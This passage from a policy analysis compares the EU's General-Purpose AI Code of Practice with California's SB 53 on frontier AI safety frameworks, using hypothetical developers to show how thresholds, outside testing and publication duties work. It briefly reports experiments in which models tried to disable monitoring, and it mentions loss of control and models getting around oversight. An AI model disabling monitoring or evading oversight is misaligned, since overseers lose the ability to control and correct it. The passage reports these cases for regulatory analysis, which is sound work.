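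The commitments still covered only the companies that volunteered. The UK government accepted four more signatories, but large developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework.

Governments let companies choose which risks to cover, so the frameworks differ. Most companies track two to four areas of risk, usually including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some also consider manipulation, nuclear weapons or loss of control over their models.

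The frameworks also left the substance open. The most easily traced outside influence came from nonprofits, through METR's original design and SaferAI's work with G42. Some companies gave up some control of their standards by tying them to what rivals do, so the least careful developer could affect everyone's safeguards.

The requirement to publish came from the Seoul summit, and no authority added checks or penalties. Outside assessors had to rely mostly on documents the companies had written, and a company that published nothing risked only a bad grade.

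## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They bind every company that puts such a model on the European market, regardless of where it is based or what it has signed. The requirement for safety frameworks comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act's article on the most capable models does not mention them. Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and companies can choose whether to sign it.

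### The Act and the Code

Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with significant effects on areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also designate models below that threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted about fifteen models above the European threshold but below California's in May 2026, and three above both.

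The company behind such a model has four extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. The article does not require the company to publish anything. The closest mention of a framework is in a recital, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, which gives "risk-management policies" as an example of what a company might put in place.

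These duties, such as "adequate" security, are too broad for an engineer to work from. Under Article 56, the AI Office therefore organises codes of practice with input from companies, academics and civil society, as Akin's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains. The Office and a board of member states assess whether a finished code is adequate. The Commission can then give the code general validity across the EU, according to its *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes the same procedure for a different code. On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued a favourable opinion on the general-purpose code but left it non-binding, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports.

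The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The framework duty is the first commitment in the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show compliance, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code. The AI Office also said it would not necessarily treat early signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time to implement everything. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses the benefit of signing for the others, and it can withdraw at any time.

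The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a company that signs it can still be found in breach. Only following a harmonised European standard, a formal technical standard that the EU recognises for this purpose, would create a legal presumption that the company complies.

The Commission suggests that companies that do not sign show compliance through a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. If Pelican refuses to sign because it distrusts outside testers, it may still have to explain to officials why its own testers are good enough. Officials are therefore likely to use the Code to judge even the companies that reject it.

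### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and required them to have no financial interests in the matter. They included Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, and Marta Ziosi, who led the Oxford memo comparing company frameworks with older risk standards. Some were also involved in the wider debate. CSIS notes that Bengio had publicly supported California's SB 1047, and that vice-chair Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the report of California's expert working group.

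A public consultation drew 427 submissions before the first draft, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs also met member states, members of the European Parliament and four working groups open to a range of participants, and held separate workshops with model providers. The first draft appeared in November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final version was due on 2 May and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began.

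The second draft is unusually good evidence of why the text changed, because the chairs added notes explaining their revisions. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), for example, they explain that they dropped a rule requiring the report a company sends to the AI Office to match what it uses for its own decisions. Respondents had warned that legal departments would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. Nobody left a comparable record for SB 53. However, the chairs refer only to "providers" or "respondents" and never name a company, and their notes would not show any lobbying of the Commission outside the official process.

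The second draft also contained numerical performance indicators. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The chairs removed all the indicators from the third draft and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

### External evaluation through the drafts

The first draft contained a short promise to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for such audits. The relevant recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which a company could reasonably read as letting it choose between the two.

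Some respondents wanted a stricter rule, while others wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were still few qualified testers, that the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could turn into a system of approval before release. Braithwaite had proposed agency approval for company-written rules in 1982, so the providers were objecting to the feature that would have given a public authority the most control.

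In the second draft, the chairs specified when outside testing was appropriate and let companies justify going without it in some circumstances. They also clarified that a company could disagree with its testers' recommendations. The AI Office would receive the results in a report when a model was released, so officials would have no formal opportunity to object beforehand.

The final Code makes outside testing the default for each systemic risk, with two exemptions. A company may skip it if it searched early for qualified testers, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then count the missing tests as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company may also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that is already on the market or has been through the full assessment.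 The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or create a materially different danger.

The company must have inside knowledge of the reference model, so the model is usually one of its own. Pelican could use this exemption for a smaller version of last year's model, but not for its most capable model yet. It also couldn't use Heron's closed model as the reference. These limits make the exemption harder to abuse than the clauses about rivals in some company frameworks. The search exemption is easier to abuse, because a company that offers unattractive terms can truthfully report that nobody suitable accepted them.

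Industry representatives said that even this version went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The companies had a fair point about the recital, which allows internal testing alone. But the Code is one way to comply, and a company can propose another.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A company's disclosure rules can't normally delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days, down from the 60 days suggested in the second draft. SaferAI had found no such promise in any company's framework, so this provision was new to the industry.

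### Risk tiers through the drafts

In the Code, a "risk tier" is a level of risk that calls for particular safeguards, much like a capability threshold. Under the second draft, each company would have described its own tiers, including one at which the risk was unacceptable. But where possible, the tiers would have been on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and companies would have followed any AI Office guidance on what level was unacceptable.

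That could have moved the central decision from companies to a public authority. If the AI Office had issued guidance on biological weapons, Pelican might have had to replace its factor of two with an official figure, or at least restate it so officials could compare it with Heron's.

The final Code omits the common scale and the passage about guidance on unacceptable levels, so officials no longer have explicit power over the acceptable level. It is unclear who asked for that power to be removed. Each company defines "appropriate" tiers, explains how it will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that judgement. A recital still tells signatories to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so officials may regain some influence.

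The final rule is stricter in other respects. Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company can add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A framework that says only that a model must not "significantly" help terrorists would probably fail the requirement to be measurable, while Pelican's trial with forty volunteers would meet it. The Code therefore makes it easier to see where a company has set its tiers, but the company still decides where to set them.

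Testing intervals changed in a similar way. The second draft suggested tests after every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold interval. Under the final version, each company chooses its own trigger points and justifies them.

### What a framework must contain

The required contents are more detailed than anything in the Seoul commitments. The right-hand column shows how Pelican might respond.

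| Required content | Pelican's answer |
|---|---|
| When it will run lighter tests over the model's life, and why | After each fourfold increase in effective compute, and monthly after release |
| Its risk tiers, and how it uses them to decide what is acceptable | Novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as those without it |
| The safeguards that each tier calls for | Filters that withstand a hundred hours of expert attack |
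| When it expects a model to pass the highest tier reached so far | Probably within two to four years, with reasons |
| Whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions | They do not, apart from the outside testers |
| Who is responsible for managing risk | A named executive who does not also run product development |
| How it will update the document | A yearly review, with the board's approval |

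The Code permits Pelican's answer about outsiders. It requires a description of "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders have influence, wording that resembles the "if at all" in the Seoul text.

Pelican must also follow the framework. It may develop, release or use the model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertain tests and safeguards that may fail. If the filters don't last the hundred hours, Pelican must improve them and repeat the assessment before going ahead. At least every twelve months after release, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it. Every update needs a changelog that gives the reasons.

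The Code also requires the framework to be "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time. A company therefore cannot satisfy the Code just by copying its rivals, but the baseline it must exceed still changes with the methods the industry accepts.

### Four compulsory risks

Every signatory with a model in scope must assess four risks:

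- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Most companies already covered weapons and cyberattacks, and manipulation was the least commonly covered of the four risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the final Code required signatories to assess it. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the Code appeared. It is unclear whether the Code prompted the addition.

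Companies must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types that include risks to public health and fundamental rights. They have much more discretion here because they decide which of these risks their model poses.

The second draft also listed large-scale illegal discrimination among its main risks. In the final version, discrimination is only one of many examples that companies consider when they search for further risks. The final list of compulsory risks is closer to the companies' own concerns than the earlier list was. CSIS describes the EU regime as covering a wider range of harms than any American state law, and that is true of the Code as a whole.

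### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

A company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in scope, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. If Pelican notifies the Commission on 1 June and plans to release the model on 1 September, it has until 29 June to approve the framework and about another week to send it. If it wants to release the model on 20 June, it must approve the framework by 6 June.

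The framework describes a company's general approach, and a separate Model Report shows how the company applied it to one model. In the report, the company must justify its decision to proceed, give its evaluation results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that officials can see the raw material. The report is due by the time of release. Providers had worried that an earlier deadline would imply a need for approval, so in December 2024 the chairs set the deadline at release but encouraged companies to send the report two weeks before. The final Code drops that encouragement and allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim report straight away.

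Officials therefore see much more than the public is entitled to see, though sometimes only after the model is on sale, and they must keep it confidential. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of the framework and of each Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. A company does not have to publish a framework summary if all its models count as similarly safe or safer.

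The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. Presumably the company decides first and the AI Office can disagree. Pelican could send officials sixty pages, conclude that publishing would not reduce any risk, and publish nothing. A full publication duty would require it to publish whether or not anyone thought publication useful.

The companies had promised more at Seoul. Publication there did not depend on any test of necessity, and they had to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. The second draft of the Code applied almost the same balancing test to Model Reports, using the phrase "to a degree disproportionate to any societal benefit". The final version allows removals to protect sensitive commercial information without this test.

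The Code would not clearly prevent a company from replacing its published safety framework with a summary, so CSIS overstates the EU's requirements when it lists publication of the framework as an obligation common to all the regimes it compares. This weaker requirement has had little visible effect so far, because most of the leading companies had already published their frameworks in full.

In Europe, officials can read all of Pelican's reasoning about the factor of two, but a biologist outside government who would consider the factor too loose may never learn what it is. In California, frameworks are public, but the state cannot check the redactions.

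### What the Code took from companies and what it added

The framework's basic design, with its thresholds, tests and conditions for stopping, came from company practice, and ultimately from METR. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared several company frameworks with the Code and found much alignment. That does not establish who followed whom, because some companies may have written their frameworks with drafts of the Code in mind, while the Code's chairs said they were drawing on industry best practice.

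The Code sets a minimum standard for security. Companies must protect their models at least against insiders and against a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar aim for its level 3 models. The Code also lists specific measures, such as keeping a register of every device that stores unreleased weights and encrypting those weights in storage and transit. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. A signatory cannot comply just by describing weak security, as Pelican could under California's clause on weights. The security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one for free, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

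The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. No company had previously stated in those terms how much risk it would accept. The change is limited, because a company may give its estimate in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code treats a company's governance as sufficient if a board committee oversees risk and at least one executive monitors risk without running research or product development. Some companies already had parts of this arrangement, and the older standards that Ziosi and colleagues studied had long called for separating those roles.

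### Who signed

The Commission published its first list of signatories at the start of August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller firms. Google signed but complained that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe, for instance by departing from EU copyright law or exposing trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the rules would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

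Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis in the case of external evaluation. Signing would also have required Meta to add two of the compulsory risks to its framework. No large Chinese developer appeared on the list of signatories.

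Mistral and IBM signed the Code of Practice although neither had published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The AI Office can now ask either company for its framework if that company has a model in scope, which no government could do under the Seoul commitments.

### Verdict on the five elements

The EU confirmed a commitment to have a safety framework that almost all the large Western developers had already made at the Seoul summit, before the Act became law and more than a year before the Code was finished. The duty would be new to developers such as DeepSeek, but they have not signed the Code and could try to show compliance with the Act without a framework.

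The AI Act determines which companies are covered, including some that never made a voluntary pledge. No company had proposed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations or the power it gives officials to designate smaller models.

The EU chose the four risks that companies must address. OpenAI's 2023 framework had covered versions of all four, but most companies had left out at least one, and OpenAI had since dropped persuasion, its version of manipulation. For manipulation, the EU came close to setting the requirement itself.

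The Code's substance also counts as "selected", because its security minimum resembles Anthropic's and will probably require the most change from other signatories. The thresholds are a large exception. The Code lets companies set their own, as long as they are measurable and the company justifies them. An earlier draft would have given the AI Office a say in what risk was unacceptable.

The EU contributed most by giving safety commitments legal force. It required companies to give officials an unredacted framework, and it made outside testing, which some companies already used, the normal practice for signatories. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules against new models. But the Code requires companies to publish less than they had already promised.

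## California's duty to publish a framework

Unlike the EU's Code, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks on their websites. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

### Who must have a framework

SB 53 requires only "large frontier developers" to publish a framework. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure from President Biden's revoked order. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

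The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a rich company cannot escape the duty by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that sells nothing. But a start-up with rich investors and few customers can fall below the threshold. Suppose a start-up called Gannet spends $5 billion of its investors' money in a year on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and had $200 million in revenue the year before. Gannet does not have to publish a framework, but when it releases the model, it must publish a short report giving facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, in the text published by the California Legislature, the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so the attorney general apparently cannot fine Gannet for breaking these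 rules.

The working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 had warned about gaps of this kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised against generic thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models, while huge companies in other industries may only be trying AI out. It also advised against thresholds based on training compute alone.

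SB 53 requires a framework only from companies that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. This excludes a supermarket chain with enormous sales and a modest chatbot, but it also excludes small, capable developers that a compute threshold alone would have covered. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

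### Which dangers count

A framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk". The definition covers only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. It excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which follows the working group's advice to look at "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what search engines and other older technologies already allow. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

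The cyberattack clause applies only to a model acting with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs every step of an attack on a power grid and uses Pelican's model as an assistant, the attack seems to fall outside the definition. Google DeepMind's own threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, does cover a model that can "significantly assist" people with major cyberattacks.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill, which set the threshold at more than 100 people and counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped that wording. Suppose a group uses a model to make a poison and kills ten people in each of twelve towns over a month. Under the earlier version, the 120 deaths could have counted together. Under the enacted law, a court would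 probably have to treat them as twelve separate incidents, each below the threshold.

### The ten topics

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Seven of them closely match something in the Seoul commitments. All five companies that the law was expected to cover had signed those commitments.

| No. | Topic | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework | No close match at Seoul |
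| 2 | Defining capability thresholds and testing models against them | Seoul |
| 3 | Applying mitigations based on the test results | Seoul |
| 4 | Reviewing results and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Seoul, for deployment |
| 5 | Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Seoul, with the words "if at all" |
| 6 | Updating the framework | Seoul |
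| 7 | Securing unreleased model weights | Seoul |
| 8 | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The working group's section on incident reporting |
| 9 | Internal governance | Seoul |
| 10 | Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | The working group's report |

The law also requires frameworks to cover companies' internal use of their models. A company may run a model on its own systems for months before customers see it, and a model that writes the company's code could do damage there. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues cited experiments in which models tried to disable monitoring, and concluded that oversight had to cover internal testing as well as products. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said the requirement came directly from that report.

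Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public.

### Write, implement, comply with, publish

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Publishing a framework and promising to follow it were already normal. The law adds an obligation to comply with whatever the company wrote.

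When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under the framework. A system card can serve as this report. Readers can then compare what Pelican promised with what it says it did. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although there is an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

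The word "approaches" limits these requirements. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff summary for the September hearing, explains that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. So Pelican could satisfy topic 5 by truthfully writing that it does not use third parties.

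### The legislature's own account

The law's finding (l) is the clearest official statement of what California was ratifying. The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It concluded that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

The finding describes industry practice accurately, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by September 2025. Its complaint about inconsistency is also fair, as xAI's handling of Grok 4 had shown. But "best practice" is a generous term, given that SaferAI's median score for the published frameworks was 18%. The finding also omits the British and South Korean governments, which had secured the companies' promise at Seoul to publish frameworks.

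The law calls for mandatory, standardised and objective reporting but delivers only part of this. Reporting is now mandatory and its headings are standardised, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and tests, so two frameworks with identical headings may not be comparable. The law does not make the reporting objective, because each company describes itself and nobody has to check.

### From the working group to the final text

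The working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than sixty responses and released its final report on 17 June. The report did not argue for or against any bill. By then the Senate had passed a narrower version of SB 53, 37 to 0. On 9 July Senator Wiener announced amendments to expand the bill. Encode AI said the amendments would codify the group's recommendations.

The legislature clearly worked from the report, because several of the law's findings repeat its principles almost word for word.

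| Point | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53's findings, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How policymakers can help | "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices" | The same words |
| What greater transparency can advance | "accountability, competition, and public trust as part of a trust-but-verify approach" | "accountability, competition, and public trust" |
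| Key instruments for transparency | "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" | "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing" |

The edits removed both references to checking by outsiders. They may have been tidying, since there is little reason to call third-party evaluation a key instrument in a bill that doesn't require audits. But they show that the drafters knew what the working group had recommended and left this part out.

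Who wanted each change is harder to establish, because the official analyses record the changes and mostly not the requests.

| Change | Who asked for it, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|
| July: duty to have a framework added | Wiener and the sponsors, citing the working group |
| July: yearly outside audits from 2030 added | The Assembly privacy committee, citing the working group |
| September: audits removed | Opponents in general; no group named |
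| September: Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered removed | Opponents in general; no group named |
| By September: "in specific detail" replaced by "approaches" | Probably three business groups, which thanked legislators for it |
| September: revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | Opponents in general; no group named |
| September: short report for smaller frontier developers added | Negotiators including the governor's office, according to a supporter |
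| By September: casualty threshold lowered from 100 to 50 | No record |

The audit duty came from amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which wrote in July that the changes implemented the working group's recommendations on third-party assessment. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee then approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from technology companies.

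The reason for removing the audit requirement is much less clear. The September analysis lists the removal first among the changes made to answer opponents, but the joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, as the committee quotes it, does not mention audits. Some respondents to the working group's draft had pointed out that the evaluation industry was immature and had no agreed standards, which could have been an argument for removing audits. The July amendment would not have required audits until 2030, in an attempt to address this problem.

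The same letter is also good evidence on the change to the framework's level of detail, because the three groups wrote that they appreciated amendments to "change the level of detail required." It is weaker evidence on the revenue threshold. The groups objected to any focus on large developers and quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek, so raising the threshold to $500 million moved the bill further from what they said they wanted, though it probably pleased companies with revenues between the old and new thresholds.

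The July bill would have let the Attorney General change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology, starting by 1 January 2027, which can only recommend new definitions. If compute stops being a good guide to danger, the legislature will have to pass another law. The working group had asked for a way to replace the measure itself as well as the threshold. A recommendation technically provides one, but it is slower than a regulation and easier to ignore.

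Some of the participants' statements addressed earlier versions of the bill. The Senate's floor analysis of 12 September still quotes Wiener's office and the Secure AI Project on the Attorney General's power, which the Assembly had dropped a week earlier. It also quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, attacking a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the final bill does not contain. These statements are therefore weak evidence of what anyone thought of the law as enacted. Adam Billen, who testified for the bill on 11 September, said the last amendments came from negotiations with "the Governor's admin and stakeholders", according to CalMatters, but he did not say who had obtained which changes.

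### Anthropic's proposal

On 7 July, two days before Wiener announced his amendments, Anthropic published its own plan for a transparency law. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that the largest developers publish a "Secure Development Framework", with redactions for sensitive information. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from misaligned models acting autonomously. Developers would also publish a summary of their tests when they release a model, and lying about compliance would be illegal.

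SB 53 contains a version of each of these. The two texts came out at almost the same time, so it is hard to prove that either was copied from the other. Both resemble what Anthropic was already doing. The company compared the proposed document to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

SB 53 covers fewer companies than Anthropic, a company it was meant to regulate, had proposed. Anthropic's examples of possible thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Gannet, with $200 million in revenue and $5 billion in spending, would have exceeded both. The law's enforcement rules are stricter than Anthropic's proposal, which would have had companies certify their compliance and focused enforcement on deliberate misconduct. SB 53 doesn't require certification, but a company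 that breaks its framework violates the law even if it openly admits the breach.

Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because test methods go out of date within months. It also said that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary, which is the best argument for ratifying an existing practice. In its letter supporting SB 53, the company added that developers with increasingly powerful models could otherwise face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, since a company gains from a rule that it already follows and its rivals might not. But xAI's removal of its thresholds that August suggests that the worry was realistic.

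### Two companies under the same law

Suppose Pelican and Heron are both large frontier developers, and each publishes a framework covering all ten topics. Each runs Pelican's biology trial, and in both trials nine of the twenty volunteers with the model succeed, compared with four of the twenty without it, a ratio of 2.25.

| | Pelican | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | People with the model succeed at least twice as often | People with the model succeed at least four times as often |
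| Result of the trial | Threshold reached | Threshold not reached |
| Safeguard required by its own framework | Filters that withstand a hundred hours of expert attack | None beyond ordinary refusals |
| Legal position if it releases without those filters | Violates SB 53 | Complies with SB 53 |

The two models are equally dangerous by this test, but if the companies released them on the same day with the same safeguards, only Pelican would face a penalty, because it had promised more. In July, Bloomberg Law quoted Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", which accurately describes the design.

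Heron could have set a higher threshold, such as six times the success rate of the group without the model. But four of the twenty people in that group succeeded, so the twenty people with the model could do at most five times as well, and no model could have reached the threshold with those volunteers. The attorney general might then argue that Heron had not really defined a threshold for identifying dangerous models. That argument would be much harder to make against a threshold of four times, because some model could reach it.

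Publication helps here, because a biologist who reads Heron's framework and its report on the model can see the factor of four, do the division and complain in public. But she can do so only if Heron discloses enough, and the change from "specific detail" to "approaches" lets Heron describe its trial in a sentence. The law also gives Pelican a reason to become more like Heron, since the state can enforce every precise promise. Customers, staff and the press may push Pelican to stay precise, but the law doesn't.

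Anthropic, which had endorsed the law, listed this freedom among the law's good features in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), calling it "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures."

### The dispute over codifying company practice

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that much of the law codifies "practices that major companies already claim to follow", which levels the playing field without creating entirely new duties. This is accurate for the framework duty, including the word "claim". Even the Secure AI Project told legislators that the bill's requirements on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

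Elsewhere Brookings makes the law sound more demanding than it is. It says frameworks must "include independent assessments", but topic 5 requires only a description of the company's approach to using third parties. It also says the law creates a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate. The enacted text mentions due care only in a finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking it, and no section requires them to. Brookings also suggests that compliance with standards such as the EU AI Act could replace compliance in California. The law allows this only for federal rules that the Office of Emergency Services has designated, and only for incident reporting. Correcting these errors shows that the law codifies company practice even more closely than Brookings suggests.

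Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It says the law lacks verification of what companies do, minimum standards, a way to stay up to date, and emergency powers.

The law's text supports the complaint about verification, since no section provides for routine checks. The attorney general therefore has to rely on the companies' reports, whistleblowers and journalists. The complaint about updating is stronger against a federal law than against California's. ARI itself points out that state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when everybody agrees it needs amending.

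SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how good a company's protocols must be. ARI says that nothing prevents a company from publishing a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. That is a slight exaggeration, because the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page announcing that the company has no protocols might not meet that definition. But a page describing one weak protocol probably would, so ARI is right about the practical result.

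ARI also says that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty to reduce it. That is correct unless the company's framework promises to act, because the company must keep that promise. So Heron again has fewer duties if its framework promises little.

The working group's phrase "trust but verify" sums up the main defence of California's approach. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers know the most about their models, so policy should draw on that knowledge, and that the public can judge developers' decisions only if it can see them. They think companies could disclose much more at little cost because the industry's disclosure norms are immature. They cite an index in which major developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about mitigations. Published information would also let the government see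 whether stronger rules were necessary. These arguments support SB 53, and outsiders have been able to compare developers' frameworks because they were published.

But this is only the "trust" half of the argument. Bommasani and colleagues add that transparency is "often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms", and they point to tobacco and oil companies that concealed their own research findings. They favour third-party evaluation because outsiders are more numerous, more varied and more independent than a company's staff. They also describe legal protection for independent researchers, who can face bans under companies' terms of service.

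SB 53 contains neither audits nor that protection. It does protect employees who report dangers, if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, but legislators removed contractors from this protection in September. An outside tester hired by Pelican therefore has less protection for speaking up than Pelican's own staff. The Secure AI Project told legislators that the bill implemented the principles of "trust but verify", which is about half true of the enacted text.

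The law's supporters have since conceded that more is needed. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Anthropic, which supported the state transparency laws, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so fast.

### Verdict on the five elements

California's law made an existing voluntary practice mandatory, so the companies it covers can no longer abandon it. All five companies that the law was expected to cover had promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit and published one before Newsom signed the bill, as the legislature acknowledged in finding (l).

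The legislature decided which companies the law covers. It took the compute threshold from a federal order and added a revenue threshold, which no company had applied to itself, although Anthropic had suggested a lower one. For now, the law covers largely the same companies that had already made voluntary pledges.

Whether the legislature selected the topics or only ratified them is a closer call. It ratified most of the ten, which repeat what the companies had accepted at Seoul, though internal use and incident response came more from the working group's report. The definition of catastrophic risk requires more change from some companies than others. Anthropic's framework already covered nuclear weapons, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons and now has to address nuclear weapons and loss of control. Judging by the part that changes most for companies,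 the legislature selected the topics.

California left the content of safety frameworks more open than the EU did. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 does not require measurable tiers or a minimum level of security, and Pelican's factor of two and Heron's factor of four are both lawful under it.

The companies had already accepted that they would publish their frameworks, but the legislature made them liable to penalties if they broke them. No company had agreed to pay a penalty for breaking its own framework, and Anthropic's proposal would have punished only lying about it. The Assembly's privacy committee also chose to require yearly outside audits, which would have been new to most of the industry, but the Assembly later removed them.

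## New York, Illinois and the federal drafts

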